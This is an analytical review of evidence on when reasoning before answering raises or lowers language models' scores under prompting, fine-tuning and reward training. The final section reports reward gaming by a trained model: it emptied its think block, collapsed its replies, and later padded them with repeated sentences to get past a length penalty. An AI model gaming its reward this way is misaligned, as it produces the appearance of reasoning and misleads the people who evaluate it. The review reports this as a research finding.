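# When reasoning at test time helps fine-tuned language models, and when it lowers their performance

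## What is compared: prompting, fine-tuning and reasoning before the answer

A large language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it uses its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. People use these models for long pieces of writing, but also for tasks with a short answer, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, choosing which of two search results fits a query better, or working out a sum. On these short-answer tasks, the model can answer directly or first write text in which it works through the problem. That text is test-time reasoning, also called chain-of-thought or thinking.

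The reasoning gain is a model's score with test-time reasoning minus its score on the same items when it answers directly. A model that labels 90 of 100 comments correctly after reasoning and 87 directly has a reasoning gain of 3 points. A negative gain means reasoning lowered the score. Reasoning takes more time and money than answering directly, so even a gain of zero is a reason to leave it out.

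Much of the early evidence on the size of this gain comes from prompting alone. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with gains of up to 66.9 points on school mathematics and almost none on commonsense questions or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output.

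Sprague and colleagues traced the gain mainly to execution, meaning the computing of intermediate results, and less to planning how to solve the problem. They call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and well-agreed formal system behind it, as arithmetic does. Toxicity has no such system, so on their account reasoning should add little when a model labels comments for toxicity. But they studied prompting, not fine-tuning, so their results don't show what happens to the gain once a model has trained on thousands of examples of the task.

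### Four ways to adapt a model to a task

In an invented example, someone on a hobby forum comments, "Nobody here wants you. Find another forum." A moderator wants the model to answer "Toxic?" with yes or no, and the correct label is yes. The table shows what a developer would supply under each method.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What the weights learn to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | A prompt with solved examples ("Thanks, that fixed it." Toxic: no. "Only a moron would ask this." Toxic: yes.), then the new comment and "Toxic:" | Nothing new; the weights stay as they are |
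| Label-only fine-tuning | The comment, paired with its label | "yes" |
| Reasoning fine-tuning | The comment, paired with a reasoning trace and the label | "The writer tells another member to leave and gives no reason to do with the topic. This attacks a person and not an argument. Toxic: yes" |
| Training by reward | The comment, and a rule that pays 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one | Whatever text of the model's own tends to end in the right label |

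Label-only and reasoning fine-tuning are both forms of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changes the weights so that a desired output becomes more probable. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, write out the standard objective. For an input x and a desired output of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the examples. In the label-only case the sum has essentially one term, the label. In the reasoning case it has a term for every token of the trace, and the label is one term among several dozen. The two methods share a formula, then, but they put their pressure in different places. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) describes the first as feedback on the outcome alone, and holds that supervision of the intermediate steps can help a model learn a general procedure.

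A developer can also fine-tune a model on both reasoning and labels. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of fine-tuning on chains of thought, describes a method that trains the model on each input twice, once with a prefix for producing the reasoning and once with a prefix for producing the label. The training loss is the sum of the two losses. Unlike a model fine-tuned only on labels, the resulting model has also been trained to write reasoning.

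Training by reward doesn't require written reasoning traces. In GRPO, the version that Adhinarta and colleagues use, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem and a program scores each one. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. If the score depends only on the label, the training doesn't prescribe what the model writes before it.

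### Switching the reasoning on and off

The oldest way to turn reasoning on or off is to instruct the model in the prompt. Sprague and colleagues asked for reasoning with phrases like "think step by step" and for direct answers with phrases like "immediately generate the answer". Such instructions are easy to write, but models don't always follow them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* suggests the phrase "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage reasoning, but warns that it does not work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

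Many newer models have a thinking mode instead. In this mode, the model writes its reasoning inside a think block, a stretch of text between an opening and a closing marker, and puts the answer after it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) uses the term hybrid thinking for a single model that can respond with or without thinking and lets the user choose with a control word added to the query. Alibaba's Qwen3, a family of open-weight models used in many of the experiments, works this way. Its developers fine-tuned the largest versions on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest. When a user turns thinking off, the software places an empty think block at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it.

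Evaluators can use the same method on models that have no setting to turn reasoning off. NoThinking, a method from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), fills the thinking block with a fake thought that the thinking is already finished. *AdaptThink* (2025) simplified this by forcing the model's first token to be the closing marker, which leaves the block empty. Both methods require writing the start of the model's reply, which not every provider allows.

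Commercial models have a setting that controls reasoning, but the strongest ones no longer let users turn it off. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max" and lists classification among the common uses for "none", yet GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject that level. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a request tries to disable thinking, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts the request at all but the two highest effort levels.

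None of these switches guarantees that the model will reason or that it won't. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, turned thinking off in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, and still found explicit inference steps in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the six models they tested, such steps were rarest on yes/no questions and more common on multiple choice, so this may be less of a problem for classification. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared a hybrid model with a purely direct one trained from the same base. With thinking off, the hybrid was more accurate than the direct model but wrote much longer outputs. Conversely, Claude models can skip reasoning on individual requests even with thinking on, and may well do so for a short comment.

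### Reading a probability from the label

A moderator often wants a score and not a verdict, so as to remove only the comments above some threshold. With a direct answer the score is easy to get. At the position of the label the model assigns a raw number, a logit, to every token. If the logit for "yes" is a and the logit for "no" is b, then

P(yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

With a = 2.0 and b = 0.5 the probability is about 0.82: probably toxic, with some room for doubt.

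After reasoning, the same formula gives a different result because the label's probability now depends on both the comment and the trace the model has written. If the trace ends with "this attacks a person", the label is almost determined, and P(yes) may be 0.99 for a comment that scored 0.82 without reasoning. A second trace for the same comment might reach the opposite conclusion and give 0.02. This tendency of the probabilities to move close to 0 or 1 after reasoning is called score polarisation. An evaluator can recover a graded score by averaging over several traces, though sampling ten traces takes ten times as much compute.

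Some systems are designed to answer without writing out any reasoning first. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent "decision models" that score a fixed set of options in a single pass and write no text.

### The training-by-inference grid

How a developer adapts a model and whether the model reasons before answering are separate choices. Together they form a grid, with a row for each kind of adaptation (prompting only, or training with labels, reasoning traces or a reward) and a column for each way of answering (directly or after reasoning). Most studies test only some of these combinations, and which ones they test limits what they can show.

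Adhinarta and colleagues tested more combinations of training and thinking than most studies do. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in several ways and tested each resulting model on three sets of competition problems, with thinking on and off. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent.

| Adaptation | Thinking off | Thinking on | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19.3 | 63.1 | 43.8 |
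| Labels | not tested | not tested | unknown |
| Written solutions (SFT) | 50.0 | 63.0 | 13.0 |
| Reward, thinking on in training | 20.9 | 63.7 | 42.8 |
| Reward, thinking off in training | 23.7 | 64.3 | 40.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the reasoning gain, which is the score with thinking on minus the score with thinking off, from about 44 points to 13. The gain shrank because the score with thinking off rose, while the score with thinking on hardly changed. Both scores need to be reported with the gain, because a reader who saw only the gain might conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's reasoning.

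Adhinarta and colleagues picked the best checkpoint (a saved state of the weights during training) separately for each column, so the two scores in a row may come from different weights. "Thinking off" here means that the think block is empty, but the model can still write out its working in the reply.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, give a reason to take the second complication seriously. They trained three hybrid models, including Qwen3-8B, with thinking off throughout. They then compared each original model's internal activations with thinking on and off to find the direction that leads from non-thinking to thinking. Training had pushed most of the improved models along this direction. When Liu and Honavar cancelled the push, nine such checkpoints lost on average 54.5% of the accuracy they had gained. On the Qwen models, at equal accuracy, supervised fine-tuning had moved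 the model more than twice as far towards thinking as GRPO had. So the 50.0 in the table probably reflects a good deal of reasoning that has moved out of the think block. Ariel and colleagues address the general problem by separating requested baselines, where the evaluator asks for a direct answer, from forced ones, where the evaluator starts the answer for the model and cuts it short.

### Two meanings of "reasoning hurts"

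The statement that reasoning hurts a fine-tuned model can refer to either of two comparisons, and the grid keeps them apart.

One comparison runs along a row, with the same weights answering directly and then after reasoning. *GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic evaluation for AI tutors, made this comparison with a model fine-tuned by LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. On one of the qualities it rated, the score fell from 0.72 with thinking off to 0.22 with thinking on. Before fine-tuning, turning thinking on had made almost no difference. This is the useful comparison for someone who already has a model and wants to know whether to turn thinking on.

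The other comparison is between rows, where one model is trained on labels and another on traces to see which performs better. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), on monitoring the health of industrial equipment, trained student models on a teacher's final answers, either alone or with the teacher's reasoning, and found that the benefit of the reasoning depended on the model. Such a result helps in deciding what training data to buy or generate, but it is not a reasoning gain, because the weights differ as well as the way of answering. In this study, the recorded score was also the best of four prompts for each model, usually the direct prompt.

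If a model fine-tuned only on labels scores lower when it reasons before answering, that is very little evidence of how a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces would have scored.

When reasoning adds nothing to a fine-tuned model, or lowers its score, there are five candidate explanations, and more than one may apply to the same experiment:

- The task needs no intermediate steps, so there is nothing for the written reasoning to work out.
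- Fine-tuning has already captured in the weights whatever the reasoning would have supplied.
- There is a format mismatch: at test time the evaluator asks for a form of output that the fine-tuning examples did not contain.
- Reasoning distorts the scores, for instance through score polarisation, even where the labels stay as good as before.
- The measurement is at fault, because of the way the study obtained its direct answers, the metric it chose or the size of its sample.

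## Classification by models that have only been prompted

For models that have only been prompted, the 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues put the average gain from reasoning near zero outside mathematics and logic. But newer experiments on classification show gains of about 20 points and losses of about 10, even on the same dataset.

### Nine models on five datasets

In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) had nine models label five sets of short texts. Two have fairly clear-cut labels. In AG News the model sorts news items into four topics, and in TREC-QC it decides which of six kinds of answer a question calls for, such as a person, a place or a number. The other three require more interpretation. The model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative in SST-2, whether a tweet is ironic in SemEval-2018, and whether a tweet is sarcastic in iSarcasmEval.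 The iSarcasmEval labels come from the people who wrote the tweets.

Guo and colleagues compared the direct answer with six kinds of reasoning:

- Chain-of-thought adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.
- Self-consistency samples several such chains and takes a majority vote.
- Tree-of-thought branches into alternative lines of reasoning and follows the most promising.
- Graph-of-thought also lets the branches merge.
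- Bagging of cues collects separate fragments of reasoning and combines their verdicts.
- Long chain-of-thought raises the limit on the model's output from 512 to 2,048 tokens.

Each combination was run five times and scored by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight. The table shows the reasoning gain in points of macro-F1 for plain chain-of-thought with no examples in the prompt. The first four models are small and the other five are large.

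| Model | AG News | TREC-QC | SST-2 | Irony (SemEval) | Sarcasm (iSarcasmEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.0 | −1.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.7 | −5.9 | +0.1 | +19.7 | +18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.4 | −8.2 | −9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.6 | −5.9 | −2.3 | +22.1 | +21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +0.1 | +5.0 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
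| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.1 |
| Kimi K2 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 | +0.6 |

The gain is positive in 26 of the 45 cells, and the median is 0.1 points. Guo and colleagues describe the gains from chain-of-thought and self-consistency on the large models as typically 1 to 3 per cent. That seems too high for plain chain-of-thought, which gains an average of 0.5 points across the five large models. The average is positive only because of DeepSeek-V3.2, as the other four models lose 0.3 points on average.

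The large changes are all in the small models, mostly on irony and sarcasm. On sarcasm, the four small models scored between 28.6 and 62.1 when answering directly, and between 47.3 and 53.0 after reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of the models that started low and lowered the score of Llama, which started high. Qwen3-8B's direct answers were right for only 32% of the sarcasm tweets, while random guessing would get about half right. That looks more like a strong bias towards one of the two labels than an inability to tell them apart, and much of the 21-point gain from reasoning may come from correcting the bias.

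### Longer reasoning and what it costs

Averaged over the five datasets, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8 with direct answers, which used about 72,000 tokens per run. Chain-of-thought raised the score to 73.9 with about 124,000 tokens, and self-consistency raised it to 78.0 with about 582,000. Tree-of-thought used the most tokens, about 2.2 million, but scored only 69.4. For GPT-5.2, self-consistency used 13 times as many tokens as direct answers and raised the score only from 87.3 to 87.7.

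Guo and colleagues conclude that moderate reasoning helps, while excessive reasoning causes instability and overthinking. Their results support a narrower claim, that tree search is unstable. Tree-of-thought cut GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0, and Qwen3-8B's scores on the same dataset had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. With a long chain of thought, the standard deviation never exceeded 1.3 points. Long chain of thought also had the best average score for GPT-5.2, at just under 89, and for Qwen3-8B, at 78.3. They call its benefit for Qwen3-8B marginal, citing a rise in average accuracy from 80.4% to 80.7%, but the 80.4% is for self-consistency, and direct answers averaged 66.4%.

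### Solved examples compared with reasoning

Few-shot prompting is the other cheap way to improve a prompted model. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with four solved examples in the prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Dataset | Direct, no examples | Reasoning, no examples | Direct, 4 examples | Reasoning, 4 examples | Reasoning gain, no examples | Reasoning gain, 4 examples |
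|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.3 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 85.0 | +5.6 | −1.1 |
| TREC-QC | 81.8 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 85.9 | −5.9 | +7.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 92.8 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Irony | 44.0 | 66.1 | 60.7 | 78.2 | +22.1 | +17.5 |
| Sarcasm | 32.0 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 63.1 | +21.0 | +20.8 |

On AG News, examples alone added 7.75 points and reasoning alone added 5.64. The paper compares the 7.75 with a "CoT gain" of 1.07, but that figure is what examples added to a model that was already reasoning, so the comparison understates how much reasoning helps on its own. The results suggest that the benefits of examples and reasoning overlap. Either one brings most of the improvement, and adding reasoning to a prompt that already has examples lowers the score by about a point.

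The overlap doesn't extend to the other datasets. On irony and sarcasm, reasoning alone helped more than examples alone, and the two together did best. On TREC-QC, reasoning lowered performance without examples but improved it when examples were included. One error that Guo and colleagues report may help explain this. The correct label for "Who was Abraham Linc​oln?" is Human. Direct prompting gave that label, but chain-of-thought gave Description, which is a sensible reading of the question but not the dataset's convention. Examples can teach the model such a convention, which it couldn't work out by reasoning alone.

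Examples helped GPT-5.2 less, raising its direct scores by about 1 point or less on every dataset. Guo and colleagues also asked for direct answers but did not enforce this, and a later section shows that the effect of examples can reverse under another baseline.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, found a similar drop in the gain from thinking when prompts included examples. They tested seven models with thinking on and off, using between 0 and 50 examples. On Amazon reviews, rated on a five-point scale, the average gain from thinking fell from +0.5 points without examples to −3.0 when each mode used its best number of examples. For Magistral-24B, a model trained to reason with reinforcement learning, it fell from +12.2 to −0.9. On a dataset with 27 emotions, the average gain fell less, from +4.3 to +3.4.

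*The Curse of CoT* (2025) covers tasks where the model must infer a rule from examples, as in puzzles with coloured grids. On these tasks, direct answers consistently beat chain-of-thought and two more elaborate methods, and even the larger models only occasionally did as well with reasoning as without it.

### Thinking about palindromes

Examples also changed the sign of the gain on a task that seems made for step-by-step work. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested models on simple operations with characters, one of which is to decide whether a string reads the same forwards and backwards. Qwen3.6-27B judged 800 strings, half of them palindromes, with these accuracies in per cent:

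| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

With four examples, the model recognised 91% of the palindromes without thinking and 77% with thinking. It hardly ever mistook another string for a palindrome in either mode. All its answers were readable, so formatting errors didn't cause the drop. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on the same task fell from 95.0% without examples to 85.0% with four. However, 14.8% of its requests with four examples produced no usable answer, which accounts for nearly all of its errors in that condition.

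Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes on tasks the model has already mastered. But with four examples, thinking raised the same model's score on counting characters from 98% to 100%. The examples showed only a question and a bare answer, so another explanation may be that they made the model reason less carefully, but the study did not test this. Larni and colleagues also warn that the thinking switch changes the prompt template and output limit as well as the reasoning.

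### Thinking about astronomical alerts

The clearest gains for large models come from *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that scans the northern sky for objects that change. Each alert has three small images and a set of measurements, and the model must classify it as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus (the bright core of a galaxy), a variable star, an asteroid or bogus (an artefact). Human experts classified about 31% of a subset correctly.

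In tests by Chen and colleagues, thinking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 48.9% to 60.6% (11.7 points), Qwen3.5-397B's from 35.0% to 44.3% (9.3 points) and GPT-5.4's from 43.7% to 51.1% (7.4 points). Even with thinking off, the models had to write a short rationale before the label. The gains therefore measure the value of thinking on top of that rationale, and are not quite reasoning gains in the sense used here.

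Nearly all of Claude's gain came from asteroids, where its accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. Recognising an asteroid means combining several clues: a point of light in the new image, nothing at that position in the old one, and a single detection at a spot the survey has covered many times. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on asteroids from 17% to 81% but lowered it on supernovae from 57% to 18%.

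Two smaller models did worse, with Qwen3.5-35B gaining only 1.2 points and Qwen3.5-4B losing 13.9. Chen and colleagues infer that the benefit depends on model size, but I would put more weight on the token limit.

With thinking on, the 4B model hit the 20,000-token cap so often that only 317 of its 1,500 answers were readable, while the 35B model produced 967 readable answers. Among readable answers, with the five classes weighted equally, the 35B model scored about 39% with thinking and 25% without, while the 4B model scored about 24% either way. These figures probably overstate how well the models do with thinking, since a model may finish more often on the easier alerts. Still, they suggest that the 35B model's main problem was finishing within the token cap.

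### Why the gains differ so much

Whether reasoning helps depends partly on whether the input contains something to work out, as an astronomical alert does and a news item about a football match mostly doesn't. Reasoning doesn't help with every difficult task, because it can't supply missing information. No model in *AstroAlertBench* recognised more than 8% of the active galactic nuclei, and thinking raised Claude's share only from 6.0% to 7.3%. Chen and colleagues think the models would need to see how the brightness changes over time, which a single alert doesn't show.

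Reasoning can do little to improve a model that already scores near the maximum, but it can still lower the score. Models scored between 91 and 95 on SST-2 when they answered directly, and none gained more than half a point from chain-of-thought. On IMDB film reviews, with no examples in the prompt, Huang and Wang found direct scores of 95 to 98 and changes of −0.9 to +2.1 points from reasoning. They describe models that focus on a minor complaint in a clearly positive review, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally change their classification because of it. Their abstract reports a drop of 19.9 points on this dataset, but that figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which have different weights, and the drop disappears once the prompt contains examples.

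Larger models can gain more from reasoning. On the 27 emotions, without examples in the prompt, reasoning added 1.1 points for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and 2.6, 6.5 and 6.9 points for those with 8, 14 and 32 billion. But a stronger model also tends to give better direct answers, which leaves fewer errors to correct. Without examples, plain chain-of-thought raised or lowered GPT-5.2's score by at most 1.2 points, though with four examples it added 2.5 points on irony and 2.2 on sarcasm.

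The evidence on subjective labels is weaker. Guo and colleagues argue that reasoning helps more when the labels depend on interpretation. The irony and sarcasm scores of Gemma, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek fit this claim, but those of Llama and Gemini contradict it. Reasoning also brings almost no gain on SST-2, which they count as subjective too. For the small models, the quality of the direct answers predicts the gain better than the type of label does.

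None of these studies trained a model on the task, so their results belong in the prompt-only row of the grid, and the rows for labels, reasoning traces and reward stay empty. The few-shot results are only weak evidence of how training would change the effect of reasoning. Four examples removed Qwen3-8B's reasoning gain on AG News, and fine-tuning on thousands might do so more thoroughly, but four examples had the opposite effect on TREC-QC.

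## Forecasting which research idea will work better

Researchers have far more ideas than they can test, so a model that could predict which of two ideas will work better would save them a lot of time and computing. The task is also useful for measuring how much reasoning helps, because researchers have tested prompted and fine-tuned models on the same questions.

One such pair of ideas concerns training an image classifier on pictures that people often mislabelled. Idea A trains two networks side by side, and each picks the examples the other learns from. Idea B trains one network and adjusts its predictions with a table of how often one class gets mistaken for another. The model reads both descriptions, without names or results, and has to predict which idea scored higher on correctly labelled test images. Idea A scored higher, but an expert could argue for either, and no one could calculate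 the result from the descriptions.

### Training GPT-4.1 on outcomes

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, built from conference papers, with 6,000 pairs of ideas for training and 1,585 for testing. If two ideas had been compared on several benchmarks, the one that won on most of them counted as better. The test pairs all came from papers published after GPT-4.1's training cut-off, so its training data could not have included the results.

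A system that combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcome labels, with an agent that retrieves related papers got 77% of the test set right. GPT-4.1 with retrieval but without fine-tuning got 51.4%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than random guessing, even with retrieval. On the pairs from natural language processing, the fine-tuned system scored 64.4%, while a group of 25 human experts scored 48.9%.

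Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on reasoning it had generated itself. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), this made the predictions worse than they had been without any training. This is likely because a model that can't yet tell good ideas from bad ones writes equally plausible arguments for both, so it can learn little from its own reasoning.

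### When an answer counts as correct

Language models often favour the first or last option they are given. Wen and colleagues therefore ask about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and count the pair as correct only if the model picks the better idea both times.

This changes what guessing is worth. Suppose a model is right with probability p when the better idea comes first and with probability q when it comes second. If the two answers are independent, its score is p × q. These are the scores of four models that know nothing about research:

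| How the model answers | Better idea first | Better idea second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% right | 50% right | 25% |
| Always picks the first idea | 100% right | 0% right | 0% |
| Picks the first idea nine times in ten | 90% right | 10% right | 9% |
| Flips one coin per pair and keeps to the result | 50% right | 50% right | 50% |

In the last row the two answers are not independent, so the product doesn't apply. A model that always chose the longer description would behave like this if length were unrelated to success.

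All four models are right on half of the individual questions, yet their scores range from 0% to 50%. GPT-4.1's 51.4% without fine-tuning is about what the last guesser would get, and about twice what the coin-flipper would. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) has a similar task that compares pairs of finished machine-learning solutions, but it uses plain accuracy, so random guessing gets 50%. A score of 40% would be worse than guessing on that task, but well above coin-flipping under the swap rule.

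### Qwen3 before and after training

Mule and colleagues asked whether a much smaller model could learn the task. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing, and labelled each pair by the result on one benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B on the training pairs in several ways and tested it on both their own test set and Wen and colleagues' test set, which they counted as 1,750 pairs. They used the same swap rule.

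The table shows the scores in per cent. A dash means that they report no score.

| Adaptation of Qwen3-8B | Wen test, direct | Wen test, reasoning | Own test, direct | Own test, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.69 | 20.06 | 20.14 | 25.31 |
| Labels | 63.43 | – | 77.10 | – |
| Traces from papers | – | – | – | 37.51 |
| Traces from GPT-5 | – | – | – | 25.54 |
| Reward (DAPO) | – | 65.94 | – | 72.73 |
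| Traces from papers, then DAPO | – | 61.83 | – | 71.35 |
| Traces from papers, then Dr. GRPO | – | 67.49 | – | 71.35 |
| Traces from GPT-5, then DAPO | – | 56.46 | – | 68.93 |

A model with no knowledge would score 2.69% if it chose the same position in about 97% of its answers, so Qwen3's score doesn't mean that it picks the worse idea 97% of the time. On a third test set, with 705 pairs from outside language processing, Qwen3 scored 3.55% with direct answers and named the same idea in both orders only about 5% of the time. Reasoning raised the 2.69% score to 20.06%, which is still below what coin flips would get. The rise probably shows mainly that the model favored one position less.

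Label-only fine-tuning raised the score to 63.43%. Mule and colleagues compare their best result, 67.49%, with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 with retrieval scored before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system of Wen and colleagues reached 77%. Retrieval, which the Qwen3 models didn't have, and model size may explain part of the gap between 67.49% and 77%. On the other hand, Qwen3's training data may include some of the papers behind the test, since nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly when the data end.

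### Consistency and accuracy

For their own test set, Mule and colleagues also report how many pairs each model answered consistently and how often it was right on those. The score is the product of the two. It's also possible to work out the plain accuracy, the share of individual questions a model got right. In an inconsistent pair, exactly one of the two answers is correct, so

plain accuracy = score + ½ × (share of inconsistent pairs).

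This assumes that every reply names one of the two ideas. The last column below comes from this formula, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and adaptation | Answer | Score | Consistent pairs | Right when consistent | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, prompt only | direct | 20.1 | 29.1 | 69.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3, prompt only | reasoning | 25.3 | 40.4 | 62.7 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1, prompt only | direct | 30.0 | 51.9 | 57.9 | 54.1 |
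| Llama 3.1, prompt only | reasoning | 27.4 | 41.9 | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3, labels | direct | 77.1 | 94.4 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3, DAPO | reasoning | 72.7 | 87.6 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3, traces from papers, then DAPO | reasoning | 71.4 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3, traces from papers, then Dr. GRPO | reasoning | 71.4 | 88.4 | 80.7 | 77.2 |

Whether reasoning helped the two prompted models depends on the metric. With reasoning, Qwen3 gained 5.2 points under the swap rule but lost 0.5 points in plain accuracy. Llama 3.1-8B, when instructed to reason step by step, fell from 30.02% to 27.38% under the swap rule but gained 2.4 points in plain accuracy.

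Mule and colleagues take the Llama result as a sign that simply prompting for a chain of thought can be counterproductive, and that models trained to reason benefit more reliably. The drop was 23 of 869 pairs, and a later section discusses how much we can conclude from such small differences. On the Wen test, the same instruction raised Llama's score from 12.80% to 36.29%, a larger gain than Qwen3 had there. On Mule and colleagues' own test, reasoning did make Llama's answers depend more on the order of the ideas.

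Fine-tuning on labels improved results under both metrics, but the improvement was smaller in plain accuracy, where Qwen3 gained 24 points, compared with 57 under the other metric. The rest of the improvement came from consistency, which the training taught directly because Mule and colleagues included every training pair in both orders and switched the label to match.

Among the trained models, those that answer directly score 4 to 6 points higher than those that reason first, but their lead in plain accuracy is only 1 to 3 points. Both groups are right about equally often when they give the same verdict in both orders of the ideas. The models that reason do so less often, but this doesn't necessarily mean they prefer one position. Reasoning traces are sampled randomly, so a second trace can reach the other verdict even if the order has no influence. Asking twice in the same order would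 separate the two causes, but Mule and colleagues didn't do this.

The probabilities worsened more than the verdicts. Mule and colleagues averaged each model's probability over the two orders, sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence, and compared confidence with accuracy in each bin. In the worst bin, the two differed by 19 percentage points for the label-only model and by 31 to 55 points for the four models trained by reward. Reasoning tends to polarise scores, which could explain the larger gaps. Mule and colleagues also suggest that a reward based on whether the verdict is right makes a model more decisive, and their data are consistent with either explanation.

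### Where the traces came from

Mule and colleagues collected reasoning traces from two sources. For the first, they looked for pairs of ideas in the same paper and had a language model extract the paper's explanation of why one did better. Most papers contain no such explanation, and only 170 pairs remained. For the second, they had GPT-5 reason about 2,125 training pairs and kept the 1,369 traces that ended in the right label.

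Fine-tuning only on the 170 explanations from papers raised Qwen3's score with reasoning from 25.31% to 37.51%, while fine-tuning only on the GPT-5 traces left it almost unchanged at 25.54%. Mule and colleagues conclude that the model can't learn the task from synthetic traces, even when they are filtered for the right answer. That conclusion is too strong, because the label-only model was trained on at least seven times as many pairs. A fair comparison would train one model on the 1,369 labels and another on the same labels with their traces.

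Another weakness of the GPT-5 traces is that filtering doesn't remove those that reached the right label by luck. There must be some, because GPT-5 chose between only two options and was right on 64% of the 2,125 pairs.

### What the reward paid for

The larger improvement came from training by reward on the remaining pairs. Qwen3 wrote four responses to each pair and got points for each one:

reward = ±3 for the verdict, ±0.5 for the think tags, ±0.5 for the word "Answer:".

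DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO that aim to correct its bias related to response length. GRPO compares each response's score with its group's average. If three responses earn 4 points and one earns −4, the average is 2, so the first three are 2 above it and the last is 6 below. GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO does not. DAPO changes how the update weights long and short responses, and loosens the limits on how far a single update can move a token's probability.

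A model can get all 4 points for a correct verdict even if its think block is empty, and Qwen3 soon learned to leave the block empty when Mule and colleagues trained it with DAPO alone. At around 24,000 steps, its responses became very long and the rewards collapsed. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the tags and the label, and the rewards recovered. After Mule and colleagues added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, the model made its responses longer by repeating three or four sentences.

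In one published example, the DAPO model had to compare two ways of making language models more efficient. It kept repeating the same sentence about one of them, then gave the right answer. The model that first trained on traces from papers wrote a coherent argument about the same pair but gave the wrong answer.

Training on traces first prevented this collapse with DAPO, but it didn't raise accuracy. Preventing the collapse also doesn't show that the model used its reasoning to decide. In both examples that Mule and colleagues print, the trace starts with the claim that idea A is superior and the reasons come afterward, which makes it close to a direct answer with a justification attached.

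During training with Dr. GRPO, the traces got shorter, often shrinking to a single superficial claim, such as that one idea is "more recent" when neither description has a date. This model had the highest score on the Wen test, 67.49%. The model trained on GPT-5 traces, which discusses strengths and weaknesses at length before deciding, had the lowest of the four. The training data also differed, so this doesn't prove that longer reasoning was harmful. But the written reasoning probably doesn't explain the top score, since that model wrote so little of it by the end of training.

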